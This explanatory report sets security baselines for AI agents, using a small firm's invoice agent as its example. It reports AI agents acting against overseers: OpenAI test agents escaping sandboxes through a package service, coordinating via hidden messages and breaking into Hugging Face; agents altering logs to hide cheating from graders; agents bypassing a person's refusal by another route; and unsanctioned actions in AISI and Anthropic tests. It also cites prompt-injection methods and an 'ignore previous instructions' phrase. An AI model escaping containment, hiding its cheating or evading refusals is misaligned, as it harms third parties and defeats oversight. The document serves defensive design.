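Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default. The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects. An accountant who knows the firm's suppliers might do much better with invoices. But the decline over a session is a bad sign for anyone who has to approve hundreds of payments a day. Anna would need more than four hours to spend 30 seconds on each of 500 requests.

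Other research suggests that too many prompts lead people to stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the action went through on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. (Some reports involved both.) A prompt to run a file called "setup.py", for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the code will do.

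Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner describes refusing several requests, after which the agent continued by another route. Finding another route is useful if the person objected to one method, but not if they objected to the goal. When Anna refuses a payment, the payment server should therefore block any payment of that invoice, not just the one request.

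### Fewer prompts, limits, delays and undo

The simplest improvement is to ask for approval less often and show more information each time. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may need more changes, but people also seem to examine them more closely. The firm could show Anna one list of unusual payments each afternoon instead of interrupting her for each one. An experimental approval screen in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) links a request to earlier actions and shows their combined consequence. For an invoice, such a screen could show that the supplier has already received two payments this week.

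An automated check can handle more requests than a person and doesn't get tired. But Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Fixed limits are more dependable where the firm can state them exactly. For example, the payment server will reject a payment above the daily cap no matter how persuasive the email was.

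If the payment server holds each payment until noon on the next working day, anyone in accounts can easily cancel it before the money leaves. Some suppliers will get their money a day later, and the delay is useful only if someone checks the list of waiting payments.

### The permission clause

The firm has already limited what the agent's account can do, in its version of NIST's least-privilege control. The clause below adds identity, delegation, approval and revocation:

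1. The authorisation server shall give the invoice agent its own account and key, and the firm shall not let any person or other agent use them.
2. The authorisation server shall issue tokens that name the agent and the person it acts for, work on one server only and expire within ten minutes.
3. The harness shall keep all keys and tokens out of the model's input.
4. The authorisation server shall give each sub-agent its own token, which shall not permit payments.
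5. Before each payment, the payment server shall check that the agent is still registered and that both the agent and the person it acts for may make the payment.
6. The payment server shall hold any payment that doesn't match an unpaid order until a person who didn't request it approves it.
7. The payment server shall hold every other payment until noon on the next working day and let accounts staff cancel it.
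8. After a refusal or cancellation, the payment server shall reject further requests to pay that invoice until the head of accounts reopens it.
9. When the head of accounts or the IT manager disables the agent, the payment server shall refuse its new requests within one minute and hold its waiting payments.
10. The payment server shall record the agent, the user, the order and any approver for each payment, in a log that the agent can't change.
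11. Each month, the head of accounts shall put two harmless false invoices in the approval queue and record whether the approvers catch them.

An assessor could test most of these lines in a day, for example by sending the payment server a token meant for the mail server, or by disabling the agent during a run and timing how long it takes for a request to be refused. The records from the last line would show whether the approvers are paying attention, but two invoices a month give only a rough estimate.

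The workload should be manageable. If the agent finds 40 invoices in a day's email and 30 match an order, the approvers have ten left to check, which takes 50 minutes at five minutes each. Under the clause, an employee could still enter a false order and send a matching invoice, so the firm should also have a second person approve new orders.

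## Confining an agent's code and network connections

The permission clause controls requests to the payment server, but it has no effect on code that the agent runs on the firm's own computers. Suppose the firm lets the invoice agent write short scripts to process the badly laid-out spreadsheets that some suppliers send as invoices. A script can open any file and contact any machine that its environment allows, so it might be able to read the file where the harness keeps its keys. The firm therefore needs to run the scripts in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and machines they can reach.

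### Four ways to isolate code

Every program relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, use memory and connect to networks. The methods below differ mainly in how much the agent's code shares with everything else on the machine.

| Method | What separates the agent's code from the rest | What can defeat it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process limits | Kernel rules on which files and functions one program may use | A gap in the rules, or a flaw in the kernel | Little computing time, but a lot of work to write the rules |
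| Container | A private view of files and network, provided by a shared kernel | A careless setting, or a flaw in the kernel | About a second to start, little extra memory |
| Virtual machine | A kernel of its own, running on simulated hardware | A flaw in the software that simulates the hardware | Often several seconds to start, plus memory for a second operating system |
| Separate hardware | A different physical computer | A network connection or login that both computers share | Buying and maintaining a machine that may often be idle |

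Containers are popular because they add little overhead, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel. Programs can call more than 300 functions in the Linux kernel, and a serious flaw in any of them may let code escape its container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so code that takes over that kernel still has to get through the software that simulates the hardware, which is usually a much smaller target. "Micro" virtual machines simulate only a few devices and can start in under a second.

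The extra delay is small for the invoice firm. If it started a new virtual machine for each of its 500 daily emails and each took two seconds to start, the agent would wait less than 17 minutes a day. Memory is a bigger problem for a laboratory that runs 10,000 agents at once, since one extra gigabyte for each agent adds up to ten terabytes.

A reasonable minimum is a virtual machine for any code that a model wrote or an outsider sent. The firm should delete the machine after processing each email, so that a malicious spreadsheet can't affect the next supplier's invoice. The payment key should stay in the harness, outside the virtual machine. Separate hardware makes sense for a laboratory testing how well a model can hack, but the firm doesn't need it.

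### Allow-lists and indirect routes out

An egress allow-list names the destinations that a sandbox may contact and blocks all others. A block-list does the reverse, so it lets through any address that nobody thought to add. The harness puts a spreadsheet into the firm's sandbox and takes a table of figures out, so the script needs no network access and the allow-list can be empty.

An empty allow-list is less practical for an agent that writes software, because most code depends on packages, which are libraries that other people publish on the internet. Many organisations therefore run an internal service that downloads packages from public sites and passes them on. The allow-list then has a single internal entry, which looks very safe.

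A package service that a sandboxed agent is allowed to use has its own internet connection. If a flaw in the service lets the agent choose what the service fetches, the agent can reach the internet through it, and the sandbox's firewall records only permitted traffic. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes a case in which an allowed dependency became a path to the internet.

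Whoever checks an allow-list therefore has to find out what each listed destination can itself reach. A standard could require that "no service a sandbox can reach shall be able to open a connection to the internet". To comply, staff could copy approved packages into a store that has no outside connection. Agents would then have to wait for each new package while somebody fetches and checks it. The store should also be read-only for agents, so that one run cannot leave files there for another.

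The invoice agent could also leak data indirectly, through bank transfers. A European bank transfer can carry up to 140 characters of free text for the recipient. If the agent writes that text, it could send a supplier another supplier's bank details along with the money. The payment server can prevent this by filling in the text itself with the invoice number.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

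In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report describes the incident in detail. The company was using the ExploitGym test to measure the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model it didn't intend to release. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking so that the results would show the models' full ability. The agents worked in containers with no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package service.

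| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training runs start leaving one another messages in the package service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service, and at around this time an internal team notices some of the activity |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test need not stop |
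| 4–5 July | The service fails under the agents' activity, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, through a different flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and stops the tests |

The agents were looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, 93% came from those 198. At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

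One failure was that OpenAI had given many runs the same login to the package service, so agents that were supposed to work alone could leave messages for each other without exploiting any flaw. They also started from this login when they gained administrator rights.

The indirect network path mattered more. On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound firewall correctly blocked the connection, but the agent then got out through the package service.

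People also had a chance to stop the test. The responders who examined the 27 June alert found that agents were exchanging messages and using the package service to move through the network, but they let the test continue. Two weeks later, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Signs of hacking are easy to explain away when the test itself involves hacking. The leaders who handled the failure of 5 July did not know about the message board, although another team had seen signs of it in May.

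OpenAI commissioned an outside review from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. The decision of 27 June was therefore outside the review's scope.

### What OpenAI has since required

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. The sandbox and the wider cluster separately restrict network access, and the code inside must not be able to change either restriction. High-risk runs may not reach the internet directly or through another service, apart from a controlled cache for specific tasks. OpenAI has also removed the package service from that research environment.

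OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also requires an automated monitor to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The rule applies whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In August, OpenAI was still building tools to halt every run of a given type at once and to end a run automatically if nobody answered the page.

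According to OpenAI, this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the same incident. An earlier alert would not have been enough, because the one on 27 June did reach the staff. The 30-minute rule is probably the more useful change, because responders now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, so its effect depends heavily on who rates them.

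### Configuration errors or a higher minimum

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them all in late July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

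The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human reviewer rejected it. The agents didn't try to break out of their virtual machines. AISI had no monitor built to watch the exercise as it ran. General security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour.

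Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". There is a good case for this view, since checking the test machines for internet access would have revealed the problem. Even at OpenAI, ordinary security advice would have covered the shared login, the over-connected service and the alert that nobody acted on. On this view, existing baselines are adequate and organisations need to follow them better.

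But patching quickly, the most useful control in the research on ordinary IT, can't fix flaws that nobody knows about, and OpenAI's agents found several. After OpenAI repaired the package service, the agents found another way out within about a day of tests resuming. AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledged that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to oversee frontier systems.

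The minimum still has to rise, even though the first view is mostly right about the causes. A configuration error that is harmless with a weak model can lead to a break-in with a strong one, and people will keep making such errors. A baseline should therefore require a set-up that still confines the agent when one control is misconfigured. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic reached a similar conclusion, having relied too heavily on the test environment as its only layer of containment.

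A trial period proves little when break-ins are this rare. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a firm that tried out an agent 1,000 times would have a 96% chance of seeing none. AISI's rate was far higher, at 8% of runs, but its tasks and safeguards were different.

OpenAI found that the instructions and harness from its public products could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. However, a laboratory measuring a model's full ability can't always use that setup. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian guidance published in November, cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

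More than 400 scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, want models capable of hacking to have no internet connection by default (Kervin, 2026, *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*). AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access. It paused its riskiest hacking tests while it tightened its controls, and was able to resume most testing by the start of October, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). That suggests the stricter default is workable, though the pause lasted about two months. The same default would be almost no burden for the invoice firm, whose scripts need no network.

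### Why layers must be independent

If two layers each fail 1% of the time, the chance that both fail depends on what they have in common:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

If two layers each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If whatever breaks the first always breaks the second, both fail together 1% of the time, and the second layer adds no protection.

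Most real layers are somewhere in between. Suppose one tenth of each layer's failures have a shared cause. That cause breaks both layers 0.1% of the time, and their other failures coincide about 0.008% of the time. Both layers therefore fail together about 0.11% of the time, 11 times as often as independent layers would. A third layer with the same weakness would lower that only to about 0.1%, so the firm would gain much more by removing the shared cause.

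These percentages are invented, and they represent failure as a matter of luck. An agent that keeps trying is more likely to find a gap if there is one, and OpenAI's agents shared information about the gaps they found. It is safer to read the 1% as the chance that a layer has a gap an agent can find, not the chance that it fails on any one attempt.

OpenAI's containers and outbound controls were separate layers, but both let agents use the package service, so a flaw in that service let agents bypass both. Separate layers can also fail together when one administrator's password opens two firewalls, or when a monitor runs on the same model as the agent it watches.

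To check that two layers are independent, an assessor can list the software, machines, accounts and supporting services that each relies on, and look for items that appear on both lists. The assessor can then switch off one layer in a test copy of the system and see whether the other still blocks a connection. RAND requires two independent layers only from SL3 upwards, but the firm can add this requirement to its SL2 baseline at little cost. It probably already has one firewall on the server and another on the office network, so it would only need to give them different passwords and administrators.

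### Logs, alerts and stopping a run

OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. A firm shouldn't rely on an agent's own record of its work. The harness and the firewalls should write the log and send each entry immediately to a separate machine, using an account that can add entries but can't change or delete them.

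The log should cover every script, tool call and attempted connection, including connections a firewall refused. If the allow-list is empty, any attempt to connect is unexpected and worth an alert. Anthropic's earliest incident was about three months old when the company found it, so a firm that kept its logs for only 30 days would have lost the evidence of a similar one. Keeping logs for twelve months is affordable, since a year of the invoice agent's logs would take up 125 gigabytes at one megabyte per email.

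Each alert needs a named owner who can stop the agent without asking anyone. The owner shouldn't have a deadline that depends on the run. A firm of 200 people may have nobody on duty overnight, so the harness should pause the agent if the owner hasn't cleared the alert within 30 minutes. *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks*, further Australian guidance, recommends automated responses that are pre-approved, narrow in scope and reversible, and pausing one agent qualifies. A pause would also delay few payments, because the payment server already holds them until noon on the next working day.

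However, Hugging Face's count works out at roughly 150 actions an hour, so an agent could take about 75 actions in the half hour before the pause, and the firm still needs its payment limits.

Ending an agent's process may not undo what it has set up elsewhere. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disable 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. Stopping an agent properly means ending the run, cutting its connections, revoking its keys and then searching for anything it left behind.

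| Minimum requirement | Assessor's test |
|---|---|
| The firm shall run any code that a model wrote or an outsider sent in a virtual machine, and delete the machine after each email | Leaves a file in one machine and looks for it in the next |
| Two firewalls with different administrators shall each refuse every connection from the sandbox | Switches off each firewall in turn, in a test copy, and tries to connect |
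| The harness and firewalls shall send their logs to a separate machine, where neither they nor the agent can alter them, and the firm shall keep the logs for 12 months | Tries to delete an entry from the harness's account, and asks for an entry from 11 months ago |
| The harness shall pause the agent if the IT manager or a named deputy hasn't cleared an alert within 30 minutes | Triggers a false alert at night and asks both people not to respond |
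| The IT manager shall be able to end a run, cut its connections and revoke its keys within one minute | Asks for a stop without warning and times it |

The firm should repeat the last test on the live system every three months. A stop that works in a test copy may fail on the live system if someone has since added a second server or given the agent another key.

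## Limiting what hostile text can make an agent do

The invoice agent now has limited permissions and runs code in isolation, but a stranger's email can still influence what it does within those limits. The firm can try to make the model refuse hostile instructions, or it can build the system so that the model can do little harm if it follows them.

### Why SQL injection had a cure

Prompt injection looks like SQL injection, which programmers now know how to prevent. Suppose the firm's website lets suppliers look up their orders by typing in a name, and careless code pastes that name into a database command:

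```sql
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE supplier = 'Miller Ltd'
```

Someone who types `x' OR '1'='1` instead of a name closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every supplier's orders. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a placeholder (`WHERE supplier = ?`) and sends the name separately. The database parses the command before it receives the name, so it can only compare whatever the visitor typed with the names in the table.

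A language model has no such placeholder. The harness joins the firm's instructions, the email and any tool results into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token. The harness can put markers around the email, and training can make the model less likely to follow instructions between them. But the markers are tokens too, and nothing prevents the model from following instructions in the email.

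In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the NCSC, David C warns security staff against treating the two attacks as alike. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. OpenAI admitted the same in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, like the agent that paid an invoice for an intern, by checking the requester's permissions, but they can't reliably stop a model from following instructions in the text it reads. The owner should therefore assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can call, and should consider not using a language model if that risk is too high.

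SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases but few had defended them. Safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches, and David C fears that AI applications will repeat the pattern.

### Training, marking and filtering

Developers can train a model to rank its user's instructions above anything in the data that resembles an instruction. They can also mark more clearly which text is data, which Microsoft found makes attacks harder. A filter is a separate program, often a model itself, that looks for attacks. It can check text before the agent's model acts on it, or check the action the model proposes. Anthropic's coding agent has filters at both points.

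Filters that search for known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", are weak because an attacker can word the same request in endless ways. David C advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which tested models with 1,804 attacks from public hacking competitions. Single attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1, and the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 1.0%. Among other companies' models, the 15-attempt figure was lowest for Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%, and was between 24% and 53% for most.

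These low rates apply only to a fixed collection of attacks. Claude Opus 5 scored 2.0% for 15 attempts when Anthropic released it, according to The Decoder. It scored 4.8% in the September results, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. A change in how the test handled blocked requests may explain part of the increase.

Anthropic also reports tests with attacks that Gray Swan or Anthropic developed against earlier Claude models. The table shows how many scenarios had at least one successful attack on Fable 5.1.

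| Agent's task | Attempts per scenario | Without injection filters | With injection filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 200 | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

In the coding tests, the success rate varied widely with the attacker. Gray Swan's fixed attacks had a 0.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts at a coding task. The stronger attacker, an automated system, succeeded in 57% of its individual attempts. The two tests used different scenarios, so their results are not exactly comparable, but attackers who adapt to a defence have defeated many published defences.

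Filters cut the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt from 57% to 13%, but the attacker still got through at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Filters like these would probably protect the firm from most single hostile emails, but not from someone who keeps sending new versions.

Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong, because Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This objection is fair for a model that runs on Anthropic's servers, but the invoice firm uses an open-weight model, so anyone who guesses which one can download a copy and practise on it in private.

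### Why a low rate may not last

Models' resistance to hostile text has improved quickly in some settings. VentureBeat reports that in February, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen, and 57.1% of the time when it had safeguards. In September's test of the same kind of task, attackers breached only two of 14 scenarios with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test.

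Other updates have weakened resistance to prompt injection. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* finds that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking these attacks, and that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 show comparable declines. Results for ordinary chat can also mislead a firm buying an agent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacked directly through chat but failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content.

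Safeguards can interfere with each other too. When Anthropic's filter for dangerous hacking blocks a request to Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests, including every one that led to a successful attack. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 itself. A customer who chooses a model for its resistance to hostile text may therefore get answers from a less resistant one.

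### How CaMeL separates the plan from the email

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, assumes that hostile text will sometimes deceive a model and limits what the deceived model can change. It uses two models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out a plan step by step. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the design in detail. In the invoice firm, it would work like this:

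1. Anna asks for the day's invoices to be paid. A "privileged" model receives her request but none of the emails, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. The interpreter runs the plan and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from an email, the interpreter gives the email to a "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return values in a set form, such as an order number and an amount.
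4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy (a short function that the firm has written) checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

The plan for one invoice might be:

```python
email = read_next_email("invoices")
invoice = ask_quarantined_model("Extract the invoice details", email, Invoice)
order = find_order(invoice.order_no)
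pay_invoice(order.supplier_id, invoice.invoice_no, invoice.amount_eur)
```

Suppose an email tells the agent to send every supplier's bank details to an outside address. The quarantined model may follow this instruction, but it has no tool for sending anything. The privileged model never reads the email, and the plan has no step that sends bank details. The attacker can only make the quarantined model return a wrong value, such as a false amount. If a choice in the plan depends on the email, the attacker may influence which branch runs, but can't add a new one.

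Simon Willison, a programmer, proposed separating the two models in 2023, but an attacker could still change the data that went into a correctly chosen tool call. For example, a plan might properly include a message to a supplier, but the email could supply a fraudster's address. The tags deal with this by letting a policy refuse to send confidential data to an address that came from an email.

CaMeL therefore guarantees that text in an email can't rewrite the plan, and that each tool call must pass the firm's policies. This guarantee depends on the interpreter working correctly, on the firm writing good policies, and on which sources the firm trusts. If a fraudster has already changed a bank account in the supplier ledger, and the firm trusts that ledger, CaMeL will treat the false account as genuine.

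### What CaMeL costs, and a 2026 extension

The firm wouldn't have to retrain its model to use CaMeL, but it would lose some flexibility. Anna could no longer tell the agent to "do whatever this email asks", because the privileged model would have to write the plan without knowing what the email asks. Somebody would also have to write a policy for each tool and keep it up to date.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because some of the language's features make it hard to analyse a program before running it. It also explains that a sandbox that permits email can't distinguish a normal message from one that leaks data, but adding CaMeL makes it possible to check where the contents of each message came from.

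CaMeL checks each tool call only when the plan reaches it, so a forbidden step near the end can waste all the work before it. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a diagram of every possible sequence of steps, and a program called a model checker searches the diagram for a sequence that breaks a rule. If the checker finds one, CaMeLoT describes it to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan.

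One of the rules concerns payments:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

"AG" means at every step of every possible sequence. The rest means that if the plan sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may be "tainted", meaning from an untrusted source.

This rule would reject the plan above, because the amount comes from the email. Taking the amount from the order wouldn't help, because the plan uses a number from the email to find the order, and in CaMeLoT a value inherits the least trusted tag among the values used to produce it. The rule would therefore block every payment, whether fraudulent or legitimate.

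The firm therefore has to decide when a value from an email becomes trustworthy enough to use. The payment server already matches invoices with orders, so it can take the amount from the order and the bank account from the ledger. The email would then determine only which unpaid order the server looks at.

CaMeLoT can also require one step to come before another, such as finding a matching order before making any payment. But it has no access to the actual amounts before the plan runs, so the payment server still has to enforce the daily cap. CaMeLoT also simplifies loops, which can cause it to reject some safe plans.

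### Simpler designs with the same aim

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) sets out the general principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Several designs, including some much simpler than CaMeL, apply this principle at least in part.

| Design | How the invoice firm could use it | What a hostile email can still change |
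|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu | The model picks one of a few actions that a programmer has written | Which of those actions runs |
| Plan first | The harness fixes the steps before any model reads the email | The values that go into the steps |
| Separate runs | A new run of the model reads each email | The result for that email |
| Reader without tools | A model turns the email into a few fixed fields | What those fields contain |

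A firm can combine these designs, but each makes the agent less general. A fixed menu is safe only if the firm can tolerate every action on it, since the attacker may be able to choose among them. According to *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. An agent that only processes invoices loses much less from these restrictions than a personal assistant that has to handle any request.

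### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick test that doesn't require a particular design. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

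Meta's example is an email assistant that reads new messages from strangers, searches the owner's inbox and sends replies. It has all three properties, so a stranger could get the contents of the inbox by sending it a message that asks for them. The invoice agent also has all three, because it reads strangers' emails, can look up suppliers' accounts and makes payments.

The firm has to read emails, and limiting the agent to known senders wouldn't make those emails trustworthy, because a criminal may have taken over a supplier's mailbox. It is easier to remove the model's ability to make payments and give that job to ordinary software that accepts only a few short numbers.

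The rule is useful in an early design meeting, but it isn't precise enough for a standard. The diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a reposting of Meta's article, labels any combination of two properties "safe", which is too generous. An agent that reads emails and sees the ledger, but can't send or change anything, could still tell Anna that a false invoice is genuine, and she might pay it. The rule also covers only one session, which leaves a gap if the agent keeps notes. A hostile sentence saved on Monday may influence a session on Tuesday, so the firm would have to treat those notes as untrusted input too.

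### What a false invoice can still do

None of these designs can establish whether a statement is true. Suppose a supplier has an order for 4,000 euros of office chairs and emails an invoice for them, but never delivers the chairs. The email contains no hidden instruction, the quarantined model reads it accurately, and every value matches the firm's records, so CaMeL would allow the payment. Accountants usually guard against this by comparing the invoice with a record of delivery as well as with the order, and this check works the same way whether a clerk or an agent handles the invoice.

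An attacker may also target the people who approve payments. If the approval screen shows a summary the model wrote, a hostile email could get the model to add "Anna has already checked this one". The approver would then read the attacker's text in the firm's own software, where it looks more believable than in an email.

Attackers can also use up the approvers' time. If someone sends 500 invoices with no matching order, checking them at five minutes each would take about 42 hours. The firm can put invoices from unknown addresses in a separate queue so that they don't delay regular suppliers. A hostile email could also make the model misread the sender's own invoice so that the payment fails, but that mostly harms the sender.

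### What the baseline should require

Limits on what an agent can do are a better minimum requirement than a maximum attack success rate. They still work when hostile text deceives the model, and an assessor can check them without measuring how often that happens. A measured success rate would depend on the attacks and the number of attempts, and it might change with the next model update. A baseline also can't require a model that never obeys hostile text, because no developer can supply one.

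Relying on the model's own resistance to hostile text is easier to justify for general-purpose agents. A coding assistant has to read unfamiliar files and change its plan as it learns more, so fixing every step in advance would make it almost useless. The standard can still require a sandbox and narrow permissions for such an agent, but the owner will depend more on training and filters to keep hostile text from influencing what the agent does within those limits.

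The invoice agent does the same job every time, so a programmer can write the plan once and the firm doesn't need a privileged model at all. The clause could read:

1. The firm shall write the steps for processing an invoice as ordinary code, and the harness shall not let an email add, remove or reorder steps.
2. The harness shall start a new run of the model for each email, and shall give that run no tools except the sandbox.
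3. The harness shall accept only a supplier number, an order number, an invoice number and an amount from that run, each in a fixed format, and shall discard everything else.
4. The harness shall not pass text from an email, or from the run that read it, to any model that can call other tools.
5. For an invoice that matches an order, the payment server shall take the amount from the order and the bank account from the supplier ledger.
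6. The payment server shall treat an order as unmatched until a staff member has recorded the delivery.
7. The approval screen shall show the original invoice next to the order, without any summary or recommendation from a model.
8. The firm should filter incoming emails for prompt injection and review what the filter blocks.
9. The firm shall not relax any other requirement because it uses a filter.

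The fixed formats in the third line matter because an eight-digit order number can't contain written instructions. The filter is recommended rather than required because the payment limits have to work without it, but it may reduce the number of false invoices that reach the approvers.

To test the clause, an assessor can replace the model in a test copy of the system with a small program that returns whatever values the assessor chooses. These might include another supplier's number, an order the firm has already paid, or a sentence in place of an invoice number. This is more control over the model's output than a real attacker could expect to get from an email. The system passes if every payment it makes either matches a delivered, unpaid order or has a person's approval.

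The firm gives up some convenience in return. If a supplier emails to ask for a split payment or to explain that an invoice replaces an earlier one, the agent can't act on the email, so someone in accounts has to read it. Suppliers who want payment before delivery also have to wait for a person's approval.

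## Writing requirements for a component that was trained, not programmed

The invoice firm's clause on hostile text applies almost entirely to ordinary software, but ETSI's rule that AI systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks" covers the whole system, including the model. An agent that writes code or answers customers also makes many decisions that no payment server can check, so some requirements must describe how the model behaves.

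### Why a model is hard to specify

Aircraft engineers split each requirement into smaller ones until every piece of software has its own. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) notes that this method may not fully describe a system that learns from data. The invoice firm would have the same trouble with the requirement "extract the amount due". One invoice might list 1,840 euros before tax, 2,189.60 with tax, and a 100-euro credit from last month. The firm could write a rule for that invoice, but it uses a model because it can't write rules for every layout its suppliers will use.

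Nobody can test a model on every input. An email of 200 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10<sup>1000</sup> forms. A payment server also accepts more inputs than anyone could try, but its code treats most of them alike. If every amount of 5,000 euros or more takes the same branch, a tester who reads the code can try 4,999.99 and 5,000.00 and infer how the server handles other amounts. Testers have no such shortcut for a model, so one correctly handled email is only weak evidence that the model will handle the next one correctly.

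A small change in input can greatly change a model's behaviour. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* gives the example of an image classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign because of changes too small to see. Rewording the firm's instructions or changing a setting can also change how the model handles emails it used to handle well. A test result therefore applies only to one combination of weights, instructions and settings. ETSI requires an audit trail for models and prompts but only recommends new security tests after a "major" update, a term it doesn't define. The firm could therefore rewrite the agent's instructions after the assessment, record the change, review the risks and still conform without running new tests.

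Faults in a trained model are hard to trace. If the payment server pays exactly 5,000 euros when it should only pay smaller amounts, a programmer can look for a "<=" that should be "<". But if the model reads 1,840 as 18,400, there is usually no single wrong weight to correct, because the answer depends on billions of weights that the model also uses to read every other invoice.

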